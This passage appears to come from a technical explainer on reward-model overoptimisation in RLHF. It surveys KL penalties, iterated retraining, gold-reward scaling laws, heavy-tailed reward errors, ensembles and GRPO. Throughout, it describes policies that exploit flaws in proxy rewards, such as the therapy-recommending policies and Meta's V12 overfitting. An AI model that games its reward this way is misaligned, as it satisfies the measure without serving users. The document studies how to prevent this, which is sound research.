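D(π ‖ π₀) = E[ (1 + εh) log(1 + εh) ] ≈ ε E[h] + ½ ε² E[h²] = ½ ε² E[h²]

The term in ε disappears because h averages to zero, and the divergence grows with ε². Eliminating ε gives

gain ≈ c · s · √(2D),

where s is the standard deviation of the reward under π₀ and c is the correlation between h and the reward. The argument needs c to be above zero. Bai and colleagues consider this safe to assume because nobody has yet optimised the initial policy for reward, so some small changes should improve it.

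In the earlier two-response example, raising the probability of A from 0.8 to 0.85 gains 0.05 points at a divergence of 0.0084 nats. Raising it to 0.9 gains twice as much, but the divergence is 4.4 times as large, at 0.037 nats.

The straight line is weaker evidence than Bai and colleagues thought that most of training stays in the region of small changes. If rewards under the initial policy are normally distributed, the best policy for any β gains exactly s√(2D), so the line stays straight however far the policy moves. The changes may also be small for each token but large for a whole response. At a divergence of 20 nats, a typical response from the trained policy is about 500 million times as likely as it was under the initial one.

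They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proved that no training algorithm can exceed a limit of this form if extreme rewards are no more common under the initial policy than under a normal distribution.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the exact gain of the optimal policy π* under a KL penalty:

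gain = β [ D(π* ‖ π₀) + D(π₀ ‖ π*) ]

They present this as a replacement for the square-root law, but the two formulas agree when the change is small. Both divergences are then about s²/(2β²), so the gain is about s²/β, which equals s√(2D).

In their experiments on summarisation and safety, PPO and GRPO fell well short of the optimum at every divergence they tested. Sampling many responses and keeping the one with the highest score came close to it. The small-change formula suggests that inefficient training, with a correlation c of 0.5 instead of 1, needs four times the divergence for the same gain. The extra divergence adds no reward, but it can still lead the policy to produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

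All these results concern the score that training optimises. The line can stay straight while true quality falls. Later experiments with a known "true" reward measured this in detail.

### What kept the policy in range

Bai and colleagues trained with PPO and a KL coefficient β of only 0.001. The KL divergence was typically below 100 nats, which kept the penalty below 0.1 points. A 0.1-point gap in the reward model's score corresponds to people preferring the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary".

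Other features of the training must have limited the drift. Clipping at 0.2 restrained each batch but not the total. The learning rate was 1% of the rate used in pretraining, and for the weekly models it halved after every 100,000 samples. However long such a run continues, its learning rates add up to no more than those of a run with a constant rate and

100,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 200,000 samples.

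The schedule therefore works as a rough limit on total drift. Responses in these runs were capped at 128 tokens, which left less room for strange behaviour.

The starting point probably helped too. Each policy began as a model that had learned to respond as if a set of exemplary conversations preceded every prompt. Much of the reward model's data came from that same model, so the policy's early responses resembled those the reward model had been trained on. Bai and colleagues did not remove these features one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

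These limits were not always enough. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range that the comparisons covered, while their helpfulness scores could still rise. More harmlessness data of the same kind would have helped little, because crowdworkers had always continued the conversation from the more harmful response, so the data contained few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

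### Starting again each week

The weekly rounds lasted about five weeks and produced 22,000 new comparisons, all about helpfulness. Bai and colleagues call this "iterated online" training, but they retrained the models from scratch in every round. In the GPT-2 experiments, a single policy kept training while the reward model changed 19 times.

A restarted policy has nothing to unlearn, so it avoids the slow recovery in the earlier two-action example. Restarting also resets the total drift to zero, which matters a lot when β is too small to pull the policy back.

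The old reward model still has an indirect influence, because it was used to train the policy that produced the latest comparisons. This is useful if the old policy exploited a flaw, because people can rate the resulting responses lower and the new reward model can learn from their choices. But the next policy may find a different flaw. Restarting also discards whatever the last policy learned correctly, so the developers have to repeat that training.

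*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared restarting a policy each round with continuing it, which Bai and colleagues had not done. The experiments ran for four rounds, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, even though each round had a new reward model. Restarted policies that used the same data selection method improved in every round.

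Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result. Average performance improved steadily but did not reach that of full restarts, and the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

The simulation was a severe test because it used a β of 0.0001 and trained for 6,000 PPO steps, long enough for first-round policies to collapse. Continuing might work better if developers stopped each round before the policy was seriously damaged. Restarting also had limits, since most methods improved little after the third round and some overoptimisation always remained.

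Reward models trained on all the comparisons from every round worked better than those trained on only the latest comparisons or on a sample from all rounds no larger than one round's data. Wolf and colleagues attribute the advantage to the larger amount of data. Old comparisons may also be especially valuable when the policy restarts, because a new policy could exploit a flaw that the previous one had stopped exploiting.

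### Fresh comparisons and varied responses

Crowdworkers clearly preferred Anthropic's weekly models to those trained without the new data, but the weekly models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison on helpfulness, with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. The first came entirely from the initial model. The second contained about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources:

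- the initial model
- the initial model with rejection sampling, which usually generated 16 responses and kept the one that an early reward model scored highest
- the policies from the weekly rounds

With identical settings, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the benefit did not come from more data. The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the weekly policies, because rejection sampling supplied another third of the mixture. The training prompts also differed, since each run took some of its prompts from its own comparisons.

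The final reward model correctly predicted people's choices in 74% of comparisons from the initial model, 70% of those from rejection sampling and 67% of those from the weekly policies. Bai and colleagues infer that better responses are harder to tell apart. This is plausible because two good responses tend to differ less than a good one and a bad one. It also means that reward models in later rounds are less reliable on the responses the policy then produces.

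Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, Bai and colleagues deployed several snapshots at once, from different stages of training and different rounds. In the two-action example, if the policy chooses A 99% of the time, 2% of pairs contain both A and B. The share rises to 50% if one response in each pair comes from an older snapshot that chooses A half the time. By mixing snapshots, the researchers could also see whether new policies were better than old ones.

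### Llama 2's five versions

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive versions of Meta's chat model, V1 to V5, with up to 70 billion parameters. Annotators delivered new comparisons every week, and Meta eventually collected more than 1.4 million. The company trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

Touvron and colleagues updated the reward models because each improved chat model wrote different text from the one before, and a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on new kinds of text. They collected comparisons of the latest model's responses before training the next version. To keep the data diverse, they showed annotators responses from two model variants, sampled with different amounts of randomness.

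Up to V4, training used only rejection sampling. The latest model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the next version learned to imitate the one that the best available reward model scored highest. After V4, Touvron and colleagues applied PPO to the model produced by rejection sampling. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for rejection sampling, and the smaller models learned from those answers.

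Touvron and colleagues mention in a passage on sampling that each new version started from the base model. This cleared the policy's parameters, but rejection sampling still passed behaviour from one version to the next through the text it generated, so old habits and gaps could return. V3 learned only from V2's samples and became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions solved the problem.

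For PPO, β was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, with clipping at 0.2. Touvron and colleagues rescaled the scores to a standard spread, so at β = 0.005 a drift of 20 nats lowered the reward by only a tenth of a standard deviation. They still found the penalty useful for keeping training stable and reducing overoptimisation. They also limited the length of training, running PPO for 200 to 400 batches of 512 responses (about 100,000 to 200,000 in all) and using tests on separate prompts to decide when to stop.

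Repeating PPO in each round would not have been very slow. A batch took about 330 seconds with the largest model, so even 400 batches took about a day and a half.

As a check, Meta scored the models with a more general reward model trained on public data. Its scores did not diverge from those of Meta's own reward models, and Meta suggests the repeated updates may have helped. Like Anthropic's split-data test, this check could miss errors common to both reward models. The final Llama 2 model's margin over ChatGPT was smaller when judged by GPT-4 than when judged by Meta's own reward models.

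### Rounds in a recent production system

At least one large developer has continued to work in rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, the last released in April 2025. Training starts from Llama 3.1 70B, then applies supervised fine-tuning, a small amount of direct preference optimization (which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model) and reinforcement learning, most recently with a variant of GRPO. The goal was to increase users' engagement, which is not the same as giving them better answers.

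Nie and colleagues measured how well each reward model predicted annotators' choices in different batches of data. These figures are for comparisons at the end of existing conversations.

| Reward model's latest data | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
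| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Accuracy fell by about 11 to 16 percentage points on the next batch and recovered once the reward model had trained on that batch. For live conversations between annotators and the model, accuracy on later batches was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. These results support Meta's earlier reason for refreshing its reward models, although the prompts and the product also changed between batches. Adding new data did little harm to accuracy on old batches, which supports keeping all the comparisons.

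Training on more recent prompts also helped. In a test on users, a policy trained on prompts from conversations with the latest model increased depth of engagement by 10.6% over one trained on prompts from earlier versions.

Real users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9% with V12. A reward model trained on user conversations scored V12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that V12 had overfitted its reward model. They now aim for a reward-model win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions improved engagement again.

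This cap limits how much a policy may raise its reward model score in one round, regardless of its KL divergence. The training also includes a KL penalty, but it penalizes drift from a running average of the policy's checkpoints, like Asghari and colleagues' penalty.

The account covers one product at one company, so it does not show how common rounds are elsewhere. Wolf and colleagues describe the practice as widespread in industry.

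## Gold-reward experiments on how far a policy can move

Anthropic and Meta kept their policies near the starting point with low learning rates, short runs and weak KL penalties, but had no direct way to find the best distance from it. Finding it would require measuring the true quality of a policy's responses at many points in training, and human ratings on that scale are too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true quality.

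This "gold" reward model was the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, or proxies, on the rest, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy, usually without a KL penalty. This training did not use the gold scores, so they provided a check on whether the policy was really improving. On the gold scale, 0 is the initial policy's average and one unit is one standard deviation.

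One riddle in the experiments asked what is full of holes but still holds water. A proxy reward model with 12 million parameters scored the answer "A sponge" at 0.23 and a sentence about a tornado at 0.90, while their gold scores were 0.48 and −0.34. The sponge answer had the highest proxy score among 10 sampled answers, but the tornado sentence had the highest among 100, so choosing from more samples led to a worse answer.

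### The rise and fall of the gold score

As PPO moved the policy away from its starting point, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Because reward had earlier seemed to grow with the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues measured distance as d = √D(π ‖ π_init), where π_init is the initial policy. They found that the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

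A larger α means more improvement for a given distance, and a larger β means that the improvement fades sooner. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d_peak = e^(α/β − 1)

At that distance, α − β log d equals β, so the peak height is β · d_peak. With the illustrative values α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = e² ≈ 7.4, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 55 nats.

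| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 1.39 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 20.0 | 0.02 |

The top of the curve is broad, so a developer doesn't need to find the exact peak. It is safer to stop too early than too late. With u = d/d_peak, the law becomes

R = R_peak · u(1 − log u),

which has the same shape for every α and β. At a fifth of the best KL divergence, a policy already has 81% of the best possible gain. At five times the best divergence, it has only 44%.

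The law cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried formulas without this defect, but those fitted or extrapolated worse. For best-of-n sampling (also called rejection sampling), they found a different law, R(d) = d(α − βd). They chose it using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

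These experiments measure the gap between a proxy and the gold reward model, but not the gap between the gold reward model and what people want. The GPT-2 experiments had a ​similar problem, in that labellers preferred copied summaries. The gold model and the proxies also came from the same family of language models, so they may share errors that don't show up in the gold scores.

### How size and data change the curve

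With 90,000 training comparisons, larger proxies had almost the same α as smaller ones but a smaller β, which fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Because β appears in an exponent, a small change in it can move the peak a long way. If β fell from 0.2 to 0.15 in the example, the peak would move from 55 nats to about 400 and become twice as high.

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Among responses with a proxy score of s, the average gold score is then

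s · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the noise variance is a third of the gold variance, three quarters of any gain in the proxy's score is also a gain in the gold score, however high the proxy's score goes. This noise makes optimisation less efficient but never makes the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed, and therefore most of β, to the proxy's failures on responses unlike its training data.

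More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but using 8,000 distinct comparisons gave much better results. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tries to provide one by treating the amount of preference data and the permitted divergence as separate budgets.

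A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold score than the smaller policy and gained less from training. The two policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both, so the larger policy did not appear to exploit the proxy faster. This comparison covers only two policy sizes.

### A KL penalty that worked like stopping early

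Gao and colleagues then added KL penalties of various strengths. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as ending training sooner would. At any distance, penalised policies had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones, but no higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

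This result is consistent with the GPT-2 run that produced gibberish without a penalty, and with the InstructGPT tests in which people gave poor ratings to policies trained at β = 0. Those experiments compared a penalised policy with one that was free to move much further, while Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same distance. A penalty can prevent a lot of damage and still be no better than stopping at the right moment. In practice, the penalty helps because it makes the policy settle down, so a few thousand extra steps matter less. Developers still have to choose β without seeing the true reward, just as they would have to choose when to stop.

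Gao and colleagues also mention that PPO's limit on each update slows the policy's movement away from its starting point. This seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they do not know why. They report no runs with different amounts of clipping, so the observation is preliminary.

### What the law predicts for several rounds

If developers retrain the reward model before the policy passes its peak, the policy might keep improving. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d covered in successive rounds add up. They based the second assumption on their finding that, without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows at a steady rate.

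If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gain is

R_k(d) = k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score at a given total distance. Setting the derivative to zero gives

d_peak = k · e^(α/β − 1), with height kβ · e^(α/β − 1)

With k rounds, the peak is k times higher and k times farther out, or k² times farther out in KL divergence. With the earlier values, four rounds move the peak from 55 nats to about 870 and raise the gain from 1.5 standard deviations to 5.9.

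Such a large gain is hard to believe. Even at the original total distance of 7.4, four short rounds would gain 3.5, compared with 1.5 for one long round, because each short round uses only the steep first part of the curve. The law is least reliable in that part. Taken literally, it implies unlimited reward at any distance if the rounds are short enough. Gao and colleagues accept that it must fail beyond some number of rounds. The coefficients may also get worse as the policy improves, since Anthropic's reward model was less accurate at comparing responses from better policies.

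### Testing the prediction over four rounds

The four-round experiments by Wolf and colleagues are a partial test because they also used a gold reward model. In every round, the researchers used it to label pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and trained a proxy with 70 million or 160 million parameters on the labels. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score rose and then dropped sharply, becoming negative beyond about 200 nats of divergence. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept positive gold scores even at high divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds helped most between 50 and 200 nats. Retraining therefore reduced overoptimisation, as Gao and colleagues expected, but their formula adds the same gain in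 every round, while the actual gains levelled off after about three rounds.

The formula also describes a policy that continues from one round to the next, the arrangement that failed. The continued policies' average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The k-fold peak does not apply to restarted policies because their distances don't accumulate across rounds.

This doesn't quite refute the formula, which gives the best result when every round stops at its own peak. Wolf and colleagues trained well past the peak. If each round runs so long that its gain is negative, the formula predicts that the policy will get worse with every round.

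Wolf and colleagues also consider whether repeated retraining would converge. A reward model is stable if developers can train a policy against it, collect judgments on the new responses, retrain the reward model, and get the same one back. An existing theorem guarantees steady convergence to a stable model under certain conditions. One of these, which PPO generally does not meet, is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's output.

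Limiting the policy's total drift can help stabilise the loop of retraining the reward model and the policy. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy weights each response by e^(r/β), where r is its reward. If retraining changes the score gap between two responses by 0.1, their relative probability under the optimal policy changes by a factor of 1.1 at β = 1 and 2.7 at β = 0.1. At the β of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used, the factor is e^1000, so even a trivial correction to the reward model could in principle change the optimal policy completely. PPO stops long before reaching such an optimum, but the calculation shows why a very weak penalty does little to stabilise the loop.

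### Errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can exploit a bad reward without moving far, contrary to the assumption behind a KL penalty. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper treats the proxy's score as true quality plus an error, and examines how often the error is extremely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

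Suppose that under the initial policy, the probability of an error above t is t⁻³, so errors above 1,000 points occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average proxy score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence from the initial policy of only 0.15 nats. A policy that produces errors above 100,000 points once in 10,000 responses gains just as much with a divergence of 0.002 nats. The same gain is possible with an arbitrarily small divergence, even if the other responses don't improve. With an exponential tail, where the probability is e^(−t), both policies would have a divergence of about 10 nats.

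Real reward models don't seem to behave this way. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence, because the sequence is so improbable, and would raise the average score by only a few hundredths of a point. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it cannot rule out sequences that are easier to exploit.

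If a proxy reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true quality rise without limit. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in Gao's proxies were not independent of quality.

This can happen even without heavy tails. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the average, but for the rest it adds an error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A response that scores 6 is then far more likely to be a mediocre one with a large error than an excellent one. Selecting for ever higher scores brings average quality back to where it started, even though the proxy is unbiased at every level of quality.

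So the same distance from the initial policy can be safe with one reward model and useless with another. When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward. They expect holding the KL divergence at a fixed target, as the GPT-2 controller did, would probably leave true quality near its initial level.

### Ensembles of reward models

Another way to be cautious is to lower the score wherever it is uncertain. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds and tried three ways of combining their scores:

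- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean minus λ times the variance

If the five scores for a response are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the mean is 2, the minimum is 1, and the penalised mean with λ = 0.1 is 1.6. If the 6 comes from a faulty reward model, it raises the mean without any deduction, but it leaves the minimum at 1, and the penalty offsets part of its effect on the penalised mean.

The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and most of the proxies had 44 million. Because people often disagree, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the gold labels in their main experiments. With PPO, using the minimum or the variance-penalised mean of the proxies' rewards reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single proxy needed β = 0.2 to achieve this, which clearly reduced the final gold score. During training on the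 plain mean, the variance among the five proxies grew about 2.5 times, but only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards responses that some of the proxies overrated.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, viewed the variance penalty less favorably. They measured how often a trained policy scored below the reference policy on a gold reward model. The table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter policy with 20 proxies. A larger radius lets the policy move farther.

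| Trust-region radius | Ordinary PPO | PPO with variance penalty | PPO with score divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28% | 27% | 7% |
| 2 | 47% | 46% | 6% |
| 8 | 64% | 62% | 5% |

With ordinary PPO, more freedom to move made a harmful result much more likely, which is direct evidence for conservative updates when the reward is flawed and fixed. The variance penalty hardly changed the risk. The method in the last column uses

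S(x, y) = (R(x, y) − c(x)) / σ²(x, y),

where σ² is the variance among the proxies and c(x) is an average score for the prompt that gives more weight to scores with low variance. Suppose three responses have scores of 6, 5 and 3, with variances of 4, 0.25 and 0.25. Their new scores are about 0.5, 3.8 and −4.2, so the policy moves mostly towards the response with the reliable 5. With a smaller policy of 1.4 billion parameters the benefit was more modest, reducing the risk from 38% to 25% at the largest radius and not at all at a radius of 1.

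Coste and colleagues reported average gold scores rather than the risk that the policy gets worse, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. But how much a variance penalty helps depends on the set-up.

Reward models have arbitrary zero points, so taking the minimum score across several models could simply select the model with the lowest zero point for every response, which adds no caution. Putting the models on the same scale for each prompt first would avoid this. Banerjee and colleagues compared ten reward models trained in the same way, with scores between 1 and 20. On reasoning prompts, the variance in the score of a good response averaged 4.71, but the variance in the gap between the good response and a bad one averaged only 0.09, so the models differed mainly in their zero points. On chat prompts, the gap itself had a variance of 2.37, so the models also differed in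 how much better they scored the good response.

Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help when developers keep retraining the reward model. Wolf and colleagues tried combining the reward models from successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores was no better than using the latest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, using the average or minimum score came close by the fourth round to the best method, which was to train one reward model on all the comparisons.

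### A pessimistic reward model

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) built the caution into a single reward model in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. After ordinary training, they repeatedly sampled 64 summaries from a base policy, picked the highest-scoring one, and adjusted the reward model to reduce that summary's score advantage over the reference policy's output. They also kept training the reward model to predict the human choices in the data. This lowers high scores that the human comparisons don't support.

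They tested it on TL;DR summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy. Another language model judged how often the policy's summaries were better than human ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model failed badly, while the pessimistic reward model gave the best result. A policy can therefore move more than 100 nats and still write good summaries, if the reward is reliable along the way. But the pessimistic model without a penalty beat the ordinary model with one by only 0.6 percentage points, so the extra freedom helped very little in this test. The benefit was larger on a film-review task with a known true reward, where the pessimistic method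 reached 98.3% positive sentiment, compared with 91.8% for ordinary PPO with a penalty.

Xu and colleagues used a fixed set of comparisons. If developers collected new comparisons and trained a new reward model on them, they would have to repeat the pessimistic training, because the old corrections target flaws that the new reward model may not have.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

It may be unnecessary to guard against every reward error. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed which responses gain probability during policy-gradient training and concluded that the effect of a reward error depends on the policy as well as the error's size.

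| Error in the reward | Likely effect on true reward |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because the policy may learn the bad response |
| A bad but common response scores above average | Harmful, because it can delay learning of the best response |
| A response that is not the best gets a wrong score below the policy's average | Usually harmless |
| A very rare response gets a wrong score | Harmless for a limited time |
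| A mediocre but common response gets a low score | Can speed up learning |

The last row arises because a policy can get stuck on mediocre actions, a problem Mei and Osband also studied. In one of Shang and colleagues' examples, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre but more common one has 0.8, and all others have −1. Changing the mediocre response's reward from 0.8 to −1 is a large error, but it lets the policy go straight to the best response instead of stalling on the mediocre one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long. Their proof assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and responses that share no features.

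Rare responses matter little at first because a softmax policy is slow to learn anything it seldom produces. But Shang and colleagues' guarantee weakens exponentially with training time, so an error that is harmless in a short run may do harm in a long one. This is another reason to limit how long a policy trains against the same reward model. By the time the reward model is replaced, the policy has usually changed too, and an overrated response that used to be rare may have become common.

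The usual test of a reward model, how often it ranks two responses correctly, counts all errors equally. Shang and colleagues devised a version that ignores a wrong ranking if the worse response still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each and measured improvement with a separate gold reward model. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4.

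The experiments also tested partial credit, using prompts with two formatting constraints. When the policy initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, giving half a point for each sometimes taught it only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct responses could teach it both. In other cases partial credit worked better, because the policy rarely satisfied both constraints at the start and rewarding only fully correct responses gave it almost nothing to learn from.

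## DeepSeekMath in 2024 and advantages from groups of responses

If a policy answers the same prompt many times, the average score of its answers estimates the expected reward and can serve as the baseline. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) built Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) on this idea and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on mathematics problems. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but has no value model.

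Leaving out the value model saves memory and computation. Shao and colleagues also considered a value model hard to train, because it has to predict a value at every token while the reward model usually scores only the last one.

### From scores to advantages

For each prompt, the old policy writes a group of G responses, and the reward model scores them r₁ to r_G. The advantage of response i is

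A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

GRPO assigns this advantage to every token in the response, whereas GAE estimates a separate one for each token. GRPO then applies PPO's clipped objective to each token and averages the results, first over the tokens in each response and then over the responses in the group.

The table works through a group of four. The right-hand columns show the same responses after someone doubles every score and adds 3.

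| Score | Minus the mean | Advantage | New score | Minus the new mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.07 | 3.4 | −0.8 | −1.07 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.53 | 3.8 | −0.4 | −0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | +0.6 | +1.60 | 5.4 | +1.2 | +1.60 |

Subtracting the mean cancels the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation (0.37 before, 0.75 after) cancels the doubling. This normalization suits a reward model trained on comparisons, because its scores have no fixed zero point. Ziegler and colleagues had to rescale GPT-2's reward model after each retraining, whereas GRPO rescales the scores for every prompt in every batch.

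The baseline also adjusts as soon as the reward model changes, whereas a value model's predictions become outdated. Suppose a new reward model reverses the old ranking and gives the same four responses 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Their advantages immediately become +1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07.

The old reward still influences the policy itself. If the policy has learned to choose response A 99% of the time, a group of four responses contains only A 96% of the time, and a group of 64 contains only A 53% of the time. All the scores in such a group are equal, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from it.

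When B does appear, the division increases its advantage. A single B among 64 responses has an advantage of 7.9 if the new reward model prefers it. With groups of 64, the average update at 99% is about 13% as strong as at 50%, compared with 4% for the plain policy gradient. GRPO therefore recovers faster after a mistaken reward is corrected, but it also converges faster on the response that a mistaken reward favors.

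### How small differences become large advantages

Suppose the reward model scores four responses at 0.600, 0.601, 0.602 and 0.603. Their standard deviation is only 0.0011, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.003 means people would prefer the top response to the bottom one 50.1% of the time. GRPO still reinforces the top response almost as strongly as the one that scored 1.2 in the first group.

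This happens because the squared advantages in a group average 1 unless all the scores are equal. A more precise reward model doesn't solve the problem. If the responses are equally good and their scores differ only by random noise, halving the noise leaves the advantages unchanged.

Random noise tends to cancel over many groups, but a consistent error does not. If the reward model slightly overrates answers that end with a friendly closing line, every group of otherwise equal answers will push the policy towards that line as strongly as if the difference in reward were large.

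Many implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A larger constant would also dampen noise. Adding 0.1, for example, would cut the top advantage in the close group from 1.34 to 0.015, but only from 1.60 to 1.27 in the first group. However, doubling all the scores would then change the advantages, so developers would again have to keep successive reward models on the same scale.

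Shao and colleagues warn that existing algorithms treat the reward signal as fully reliable. They point out that about 20% of the labels are incorrect even in PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of mathematical solutions, and suggest that future algorithms should account for the reward model's uncertainty.

### The DeepSeekMath run

Training started from a model already trained on worked solutions. It used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. For each question, the policy generated 64 responses of up to 1,024 tokens. The KL coefficient β was 0.04 and the learning rate was 0.000001.

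The reward model was a network trained on labels from a rule that checked whether answers were correct, rather than on human preferences. Its errors were therefore about matters of fact, which makes them easier to detect than errors about what people like.

| Test | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| CMATH, Chinese school problems | 84.6% | 88.8% |

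The gain on CMATH is notable because the training questions were all in English.

DeepSeekMath updates the policy with only one gradient step per batch, when every probability ratio is still 1, so its results provide no evidence that clipping helps. The small learning rate and the KL penalty kept the policy from moving too fast or too far.

Clipping may matter little even with several steps per batch. In experiments with human-preference reward models, *Back to Basics* found that PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and that removing it slightly improved the reward. The paper's explanation is that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so large, destructive updates are rare. The paper did not study overoptimisation, so it doesn't show whether clipping helps when the policy can exploit the reward model.

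Shao and colleagues also found that training raised the accuracy of a majority vote among several answers, but not the chance that at least one of the answers was correct. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly made correct answers more frequent rather than giving the model new abilities.

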